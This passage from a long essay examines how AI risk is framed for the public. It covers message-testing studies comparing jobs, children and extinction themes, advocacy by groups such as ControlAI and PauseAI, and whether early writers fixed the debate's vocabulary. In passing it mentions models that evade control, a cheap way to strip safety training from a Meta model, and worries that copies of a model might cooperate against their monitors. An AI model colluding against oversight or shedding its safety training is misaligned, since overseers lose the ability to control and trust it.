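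The method also measures only relative appeal. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to about zero, and some theme would have come last even if participants had found every message gripping. When people don't have to choose between dangers, the gap can look small. In a poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a campaign statement, 73 per cent wanted to protect children and families from AI designed to create emotional dependency, and 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The campaign chose its own questions, and asking about a ban isn't the same as testing a message about extinction, but these figures give little reason to think the public can't take the subject seriously.

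Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The average for mental health was low mainly because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero. The existential risk messages might also have done better with different writers.

### Would the support last?

Campaigners need people who will still be helping in a year, and a test of immediate responses can't identify them. Suppose a message about jobs gets 30 of every 100 readers to sign a petition, and three of them are still active a year later. A message about extinction gets only ten to sign, but five of them are still active. The test would favour the jobs message, although the extinction message produces more long-term supporters. These numbers are invented, and the result could easily go the other way.

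The participants also didn't have to act on the messages, and nobody argued against them. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

In a British trial published in 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act.

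| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| What they did | Chose between short messages | Read about a harm, then answered questions about acting |
| Strongest | Jobs, then children | Environmental harms (100 on an index) |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | Last of 11 harms (14) |

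The index appears to be relative, with the strongest harm set at 100, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated preference, although signing takes only a few seconds. Social Change Lab had warned in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in controlled tests may fail in a real campaign.

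The studies' findings are consistent about extinction but differ about jobs. Job loss is the harm people tend to mention first unprompted, but in the British trial, messages about it were only moderately effective at getting people to act. Anger predicted action but anxiety didn't, so a frightening message may hold people's attention without getting them to do anything.

Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, which is the most useful result for anyone worried about extinction. People may find the danger easier to believe when they can see how it would happen. In a 2026 poll by NORC at the University of Chicago, 77 per cent of Americans said that AI was already behaving in ways its developers didn't intend, or was likely to, which fits this explanation.

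Both trials compared extinction with other subjects, whereas Carpenter and Young's test of "killer robots" kept the danger the same and changed only the words. The trials therefore can't show whether a campaigner who wants to talk about extinction should call it "extinction", "loss of control" or "catastrophic risk". Both also took place before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and Trump's reply brought the subject to a much larger audience.

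### Should extinction be the first sentence?

In 2026 some newcomers to AI safety used these results to argue that the field leads with its least effective message. They wanted it to keep working on extinction risk but stop opening with it. Beyond the surveys, they noted that the campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

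The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. The neighbours of a data centre can also influence a local decision, which Londoners can't do with superintelligence. So the marchers' problem may have been the lack of a winnable demand as much as the word "extinction".

A stronger part of the argument is that a narrow concern can lead to broad rules. The British teenager Molly Russell died after seeing harmful material on social media, and her father's campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the content she saw. Rules about children's chatbots might similarly let officials demand tests and incident reports that would be useful against bigger dangers. But the Online Safety Act deals only with online platforms, and nobody has yet shown that a law on companion chatbots would lead to one on machines that escape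 control.

One reader of this argument found the case for extinction risk unconvincing and said they would join a movement against visible harms but not one solely about extinction. Such people would make the movement bigger, but they might leave once it had won rules for chatbots, or oppose its next demand. Shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, Leicht made a related objection in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warning that advocates who tried to create mass pressure were "summoning spirits" they couldn't control. People angry about jobs may want tariffs or subsidies instead of safety tests.

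Nate Soares took nearly the opposite view to the softeners in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage*. He argued that people who sound ashamed of their fears about AI teach listeners to treat those fears as shameful, and that advocates should say what they believe. The campaign group ControlAI did this with politicians. A team of three persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back its call for AI safety measures. One staff member later repeated the approach in Canada, where a cross-party group of MPs signed a statement and parliament held hearings on superintelligence.

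Members of the US Congress have also become more willing to discuss the subject. By one count, 40 of them, about 7 per cent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by the middle of 2026, compared with a handful in early 2023. The claimed doubling time of five and a half months can describe only a recent spurt. If the handful was five, that rate would have produced about 1,000 members by mid-2026, nearly twice as many as Congress has. Growth from five to 40 means the number doubled about every 14 months. Some of the 40 may have been reacting to new AI models rather than to anything advocates said.

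Supporters of plain speaking can point to what happens when advocates soften the message. About ten groups, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a single risk, in case officials disagreed with one and stopped reading. One think tank argued for two weeks that they should name some, then gave up and sent its own submission. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, fewer than 1 per cent discussed existential risk explicitly, and about 7 per cent raised something like loss of control. If officials mostly hear about child safety, they will probably write rules about that. At the G7 in 2026, child safety was the main priority among AI risks, and ministers left loss of control out of their declaration.

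These successes and failures are consistent with the message tests. Somebody who meets an MP can answer questions for half an hour, whereas the Americans in the test saw each message for a few seconds. There is also nothing to compare ControlAI's total with, because nobody knows how many of the same politicians would have signed a milder statement. "Extinction" seems to be a poor slogan for strangers, but it can still work in a conversation. Leading with jobs in other settings needn't undermine those conversations, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that extinction headlines don't make readers care less about other harms.

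Some campaigners already avoid choosing between framings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who make online videos, part of a drive to warn the public that superintelligent AI could end civilisation. The fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, but videos about automation at work counted.

### Who was able to change what

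The switch from "friendly AI" to "alignment" took a few weeks of redrafting. The people who made it could do so because they were most of the people using the old term. By the time companies with thousands of staff had adopted the new one, that group could no longer decide what it meant. Kyle and Lutnick needed even less agreement, since each could rename an institute by announcing it. Birtwistle could only object, and a later minister could change the name again just as easily.

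Changing the lead concern is harder for advocates. Trippenbach and colleagues admit in a footnote that their conclusion will seem wrong to readers in the AI safety community, because "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They suspect that people moved by such warnings are unusual. If so, this is a founder effect, in which a movement recruited by talk of extinction keeps using the message that worked on its own members. To change that message, advocates would have to lead with dangers that many of them consider secondary, and later explain to new supporters what had worried them all along.

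They also can't make the change just by agreeing among themselves, because anyone with a large enough audience can put extinction back in the headlines. Coxon and Hubinger did so in September 2026, less than a year after Trippenbach and colleagues advised against it.

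## The argument that a few early voices locked the framings in

When Coxon and Hubinger warned of extinction in September 2026, they were repeating a warning that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had given more than 20 years earlier. Someone who thinks the early advocates fixed the terms of the debate could take this as evidence. The full argument has five premises:

1. A few people supplied the framings that everyone now uses for AI risk.
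2. Other framings were available at the time.
3. The early framings reinforced themselves, so that each use made further use more likely.
4. Revising them became costly.
5. The debate is worse as a result.

If the first four claims are true, the framings were locked in. The fifth claim is that this was bad. Someone could accept the first four and reject the fifth, for example by thinking that "existential risk" stuck through luck but is still a good term.

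### The early advocates and their predecessors

The worry is older than any of the early advocates. Turing and Wiener had both raised it by 1960, and in 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. But none of the three founded an institute or recruited people to work on the problem.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom did both, and between 2001 and 2014 they gave the subject much of its vocabulary. Others were also raising concerns before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, spoke about AI risk on a conference panel in 2013. In April 2014, a few months before the book, he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". That October, Elon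 Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

Russell and his co-authors described a problem that engineers might solve, whereas comparing AI to a demon doesn't suggest an engineering solution. A newspaper reader in 2014 could have picked up either framing without coming across Bostrom's definition.

Most AI researchers weren't interested in this. One who joined the field in those years recalls that colleagues dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy and Russell as a specialist in outdated methods. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning (the technique behind today's models), all played down the danger. By 2016 people were more polite. If a researcher told strangers at a conference that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and then talk about their own work on computer vision.

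When Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023, the warning had hardly changed since 2014, but AI had become more capable. This suggests that advances in AI did more to persuade researchers than anyone's choice of words, and that the early framings hadn't stopped them from changing their minds.

The first premise is true of "existential risk" but not of most other expressions in the debate. A sceptic came up with "p(doom)", the Terminator came from a film that had nothing to do with the early advocates, and "frontier AI" got its current meaning in 2023. The contrast with present harms came largely from the early advocates' critics.

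Bareis and colleagues cite the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the idea of "existential risk" to seven overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four others. If they are right, even this idea owes less to individuals than it seems to, and someone else in the same circles might have said much the same thing if Bostrom had never written his paper. That would make the outcome less of an accident, though the circles were still small.

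### Yudkowsky's founder effects

People inside AI safety have made their own version of the complaint. One researcher, whose work became better known because Yudkowsky took an interest in it, lists three founder effects that Yudkowsky had on the field and that still do harm:

- The main plan is to race to build a friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
- Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, is the most important unsolved philosophical problem for AI safety. Metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, is already solved.
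- Academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, but the problems aren't that hard, so AI researchers can solve them along the way.

Others disputed the list. One objected that the field can, without conflict, work as fast as possible on making AI safe and also campaign for a ban on dangerous AI. The same person thought computer science now offers tools that philosophers never had for solving philosophical problems. Somebody else replied that OpenAI had made exactly this mistake about racing, when its mission changed from making sure that AI benefits humanity to building it first.

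Only the first item is close to a framing in Entman's sense, because it includes a remedy. The other two are opinions about what to study and whom to trust. Yudkowsky's institute replaced the term "Friendly AI" in 2014, but according to the list, the plan behind it survived. So founder effects can outlast the founder's vocabulary, and counting words would miss them. Yudkowsky now argues against racing, so he may be finding that a founder can't simply withdraw an idea. But companies also have commercial reasons to race, and would have them even if he had never written anything.

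The interest in decision theory is a better test, because no obvious commercial motive explains it. The list describes it as a fluke. AI companies, where Yudkowsky had less influence, hardly mention decision theory in their official publications. Academic philosophers study the subject but show little interest in the version popular among Yudkowsky's readers. If decision theory were obviously central to AI safety, people outside his circle should have concluded that too.

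A colleague replied that they would have got there eventually, because anyone who thinks about digital minds soon wonders how an AI should act when thousands of copies of it face the same choice. The list's author countered that Yudkowsky had once held back his own theory, dropped hints about it and asked people at his institute to work it out. None of them got close until the list's author, an outsider, published a similar idea. But safety researchers at the leading companies do raise the subject in private, usually when they worry that copies of a model might cooperate against the people monitoring them. This dispute is about a technical topic, but the same method would work for framings, since it compares places the founder influenced with places he didn't.

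### If Bostrom had written "loss of control"

The second premise is easy to accept for "existential risk", which had several rivals. It is harder to say what a different choice would have changed, for example if Bostrom's 2002 paper had introduced "loss of control" instead.

The term would have covered only part of Bostrom's list of disasters. An asteroid strike doesn't involve losing control of anything, so he would have needed another name for the rest, and AI might not have ended up in the same field of research as asteroids and pandemics. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would have a different name. Bostrom would also have had less reason to define humanity's potential, so critics of transhumanism couldn't have objected that "existential risk" treats a contented society without advanced technology as a catastrophe.

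The law would probably look much the same in 2026. Legislators would still have wanted to stop terrorists from using AI to make a nerve agent, a danger that exists even when people have full control of the AI. California's list of incidents includes both weapons and models that evade control, so its lawmakers would have found "catastrophic risk" just as useful. Picture editors would still have had *The Terminator*, which works well as an illustration of losing control.

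Something close to this experiment has already happened. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark wrote about control in 2014. The 2023 pause letter did too, and Bender, Gebru and their co-authors still rejected it. The test is imperfect, because the letter also discussed digital minds and its readers had probably already heard of existential risk. Still, it gives little reason to think that the language of control would have prevented the quarrel with people worried about present harms.

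The idea of "loss of control" has also become about as common as the 2002 paper's framing. It was already the more common of the two in the submissions to the United Nations dialogue on AI.

### What could have reinforced them?

Early framings could have reinforced themselves in at least five ways. The evidence is good for some and almost absent for others.

Recruitment is the best documented of the ways early voices could have locked in their framings. Carrick Flynn, who had handled recruitment at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a guide for effective altruists who wanted to work on AI. He suggested short introductions for beginners, but once they were hooked, he wrote, "the best resource remains Superintelligence". He held Bostrom up as the kind of researcher the field lacked, and hoped for a "strong self-reinforcing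 career network". A commenter complained that the gap in status between someone like Bostrom or Yudkowsky and an ordinary effective altruist discouraged people from having ideas. The commenter said this gap was wider than the one between professor and students in any class they had taken.

This shows that newcomers met the founders' framing first and had social reasons to respect it, but not that they kept it. Flynn later marked the post as no longer endorsed.

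Repetition by other writers is also easy to observe. Researchers who wanted a computer to recognise posts about abstract AI risk gave it example sentences to compare the posts with, including one about nanobots that take the Earth apart to make paper clips. Every reader of their study sees the image again, even though the researchers weren't using it as a warning.

Opponents repeat the early framings too. When Trump told a huge audience that AI would not destroy the world, he also told them that some people think it will. This can strengthen a framing even if most of the audience agrees with the denial, because the next speaker can assume that everybody knows what the argument is about.

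The evidence on press habits shows that a few people dominated coverage, but not much more. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of American and British coverage over 30 years, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. In another sample, a single journalist wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles. If so few people supply and write the stories, their favourite framings will appear throughout the coverage. But it is only conjecture that these were the early advocates' framings. For most of those 30 years, nearly all the famous AI researchers thought talk of extinction was silly, so the concentration of coverage may have worked against the early advocates.

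Funding is in theory the most plausible mechanism, but it is also the least tested. Beard and Torres only suspect that funding kept some critics quiet, and nobody appears to have shown that a grant depended on using a particular term. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the wording of successful and unsuccessful grant applications, if funders released them.

### Do the early framings dominate?

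An early framing should be most likely to persist on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Three researchers analysed 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They distinguished abstract risk, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal, from tangible risk, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. One of their examples of tangible risk was a report that anyone with less than $200 could remove the safety training from one of Meta's models.

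The researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk and used a computer to measure which set each post resembled more. In a sample of 40 posts that people had also sorted, the computer's sorting matched theirs 85 per cent of the time. The share of posts about tangible risks rose from 28.5 per cent before ChatGPT to 39.5 per cent afterwards.

The older framing still accounted for about three in five posts, but its share fell by 11 percentage points in a year. An outside event shouldn't have moved it that far if it had settled like the share of red balls in a mature urn. But the shift was towards misuse by criminals and terrorists rather than discrimination or lost jobs, so it brought LessWrong closer to the governments drafting laws on frontier AI than to the field of AI ethics.

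The researchers also found a smaller shift after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That may just be the first shift measured again, because most of the posts from before GPT-4 also came from before ChatGPT.

The researchers conclude that the forum didn't split into camps, partly because up to 94 per cent of authors had written about both kinds of risk. This figure is hard to believe. The 454 authors wrote just under two posts each on average, so if each post covered only one kind of risk, nearly every author would have to have written exactly two. Perhaps the researchers counted some posts as belonging to both kinds. The figure doesn't show that people who worry about superintelligence also write about malware, though they may well do so.

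Outside LessWrong, there was little early coverage compared with what followed. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. An early framing could therefore keep its lead in the press only if later writers copied it. Without copying, a framing used in every article from the first six months would have appeared in only about 14 per cent of the year's articles.

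They seem to have copied the alarm more than the reason for it. Ryazanov and colleagues took 200 sentences with danger-related language from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. The increase came mainly from sentences about particular uses of AI, such as fraud. Vague references to the dangers of AI roughly doubled, to just under 30 per cent, and warnings about extinction may have influenced some of these. The pause letter came out during the second period, so its supporters had ample opportunity to dominate the coverage.

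*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a larger study that covers a longer period. Its 42,853 English-language articles came from 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. It found 16,312 such articles, some of which mentioned several kinds of harm.

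| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election lies | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Relying too much on AI, poor mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Images of child abuse, violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

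About 1,180 of the AI articles the researchers gathered, less than 3 per cent, mentioned existential risk. The researchers had started with a list of risks that others drew up from eight government policies and 16 company policies, and added existential risk because it was missing.

The percentages are approximate. GPT-4o did badly on six of the original 12 categories, so Allaham and colleagues dropped those. They couldn't read most of the articles on their initial list, often because of paywalls. But the share for existential risk would have to be several times higher to match the share for jobs and elections.

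AI professionals don't seem bound by the early advocates' framings either. Anthis and colleagues found existential risk among dozens of topics on Twitter and in newspapers, alongside cancer, robot vacuum cleaners and the Hollywood strike. One of their interviewees compared today's AI companies to the British manufacturers who bought cheap Indian cotton and sold it back as finished goods, ruining India's own textile industry. He was worried about power and dependence, and his framing came from the history of empire. Another said that when he hears words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

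Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", reports on a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. An open question helps show which framing comes to mind first, but someone who names fraud may still think extinction possible. The survey that Alexander cites asked about extinction directly and found much more concern.

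A smaller survey of 111 AI experts may help explain the difference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who hear them, or people who are already worried may go looking for them. In either case, a framing that many AI experts haven't properly encountered can't have locked in the whole debate.

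However, a framing can be powerful without being common. One dinner with a prime minister may affect policy more than a thousand articles about fraud, and the early advocates were better at persuading powerful people in private than at influencing newspaper coverage.

### The blank page of 2023

Anton Leicht, who warned advocates against trying to build a mass movement, describes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* how they succeeded without one. He credits repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates for Rishi Sunak's decisions, as British prime minister, to found the AI Safety Institute and hold the Bletchley summit. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were glad of any expert who could explain it. Advocates explained it and gave their warnings at the same time. They were framing the issue "on a blank piece of paper", so they could talk to conservatives about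 national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies.

By early 2025, politicians thought they understood AI, and many in Washington saw safety as the kind of regulation that Joe Biden had favoured. An aide could find out in a minute which side an expert had taken on California's SB 1047. Leicht doubts that new words would help. If the former head of an AI safety group returns as head of an AI security group with the same proposals, a Republican will ask what has changed, and it won't be enough to say that "security" sounds better to Republicans. Leicht thinks advocates would have to give up some of their proposals, but he saw little discussion of which ones.

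This is the best evidence that the framings were hard to revise, but it fits the argument about early voices badly. If politicians had no set views on AI risk in 2023, Bostrom and Yudkowsky hadn't locked in a framing for them in the previous 20 years. Within about two years, advocates gained a lasting reputation for belonging to one side, and they would have gained it even if they had said "loss of control" or "catastrophic risk" from the start. It isn't clear that the press saw them that way. In the study by Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning ones.

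An older choice may have been harder to reverse. Leicht thinks effective altruists decided early on to be an elite movement, and that their organisations, leaders and arguments all developed to suit that choice. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly describes a history of playing an "inside game". A group that has spent ten years hiring people who can brief ministers will find it hard to draw crowds to public meetings, whatever words it uses. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants.

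Advocates changed their terms several times without much trouble, from "friendly AI" to "alignment" and from "existential risk" to "extinction". The fourth premise is therefore more convincing about their alliances and habits than about their terms.

### Should they have waited?

Some advocates saw the danger of lock-in well before 2023. Flynn's guide reported a wide consensus in the community against proposing detailed AI policies too soon. The reason he gave was path dependence. It is hard to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He thought anyone could safely make only three or four recommendations to governments: to fund safety research, to commit to the common good, to avoid arms races and, more tentatively, to set up joint research projects between countries.

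One commenter, who claimed an inside view of policymaking, agreed that early choices can be hard to undo but saw this as a reason for advocates to speak up. If they kept quiet, governments would still make AI policy, with advice from people who cared less about getting it right. China had just published a national AI strategy, and Washington's think tanks were hiring. Whoever spoke first would have unusual influence over the framing, and it was probably better for officials to hear about AI as a safety problem than as a military advantage. The commenter added that publishing an idea gets other people to work on it, and that people can learn from small early mistakes while those mistakes still do little harm.

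The commenter was right that AI wouldn't stay neglected, and Leicht's account of Sunak is a good example of an early speaker gaining influence. But Flynn's fear also came true in a way, since backing one Californian bill was still hurting its supporters' reputations after the governor vetoed it. An advocate who had waited for perfect wording would have avoided that damage, but would probably have had no influence on the summit.

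The fifth premise, that the early framings made the debate worse, has some support among AI safety experts. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine worried that the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, and six thought it could communicate better with the wider world. Four thought that some voices pushed views that were too extreme or weird, and three thought the field had underestimated the public and the chances of passing laws. The interviews also included criticism of terms like "x-risk" and "p(doom)" as jargon that puts off newcomers and sounds a little cultish.

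McLean acknowledges that everyone he chose already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and he describes the result as his own interpretation of loosely structured conversations. Six people made the complaint, but the other 11 didn't necessarily disagree with it. The critics also wanted different things. One reader noticed that half of them seemed to be complaining about the other half, with some wanting the movement to be less extreme and others wanting it to stop helping AI companies.

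Readers who replied to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, McLean's article on these complaints, defended some of the old habits. One thought "x-risk" was useful jargon for an idea that would sound weird under any name. Another worried more about the opposite mistake, in which advocates who want to sound normal talk about AI-designed bioweapons while privately thinking a machine takeover is more likely. This reader's concern was that officials then write rules for the wrong danger.

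The early warnings may also have encouraged people to build the AI they warned about. Anthis and colleagues note that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start the company. They suggest that a message like "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules" gets shorter as it spreads, until investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. They didn't test this, and Altman's compliment to a critic doesn't prove what motivated him. If they are right, different wording would hardly have helped, because any honest warning about very powerful AI implies that it may be possible, and some people who hear that will want to build it.

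By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, the early framings were a mistake only if a better one was available at the time. The messages about jobs and children that Trippenbach and colleagues tested in 2025 don't meet that condition. In 2014 nobody had compared such messages on a large scale, and children didn't use the chatbots that an advocate would have been warning their parents about.

"Loss of control" is a better candidate, since Russell and his co-authors were already using the idea in 2014. It was plain and accurate, and didn't require a view about humanity's potential. The early advocates could have used it more, although the reception of the pause letter suggests they would have gained less than they might have hoped. The case against the jargon is simpler, because anyone could have learned in 2010 that "x-risk" puzzled strangers by trying the term on them.
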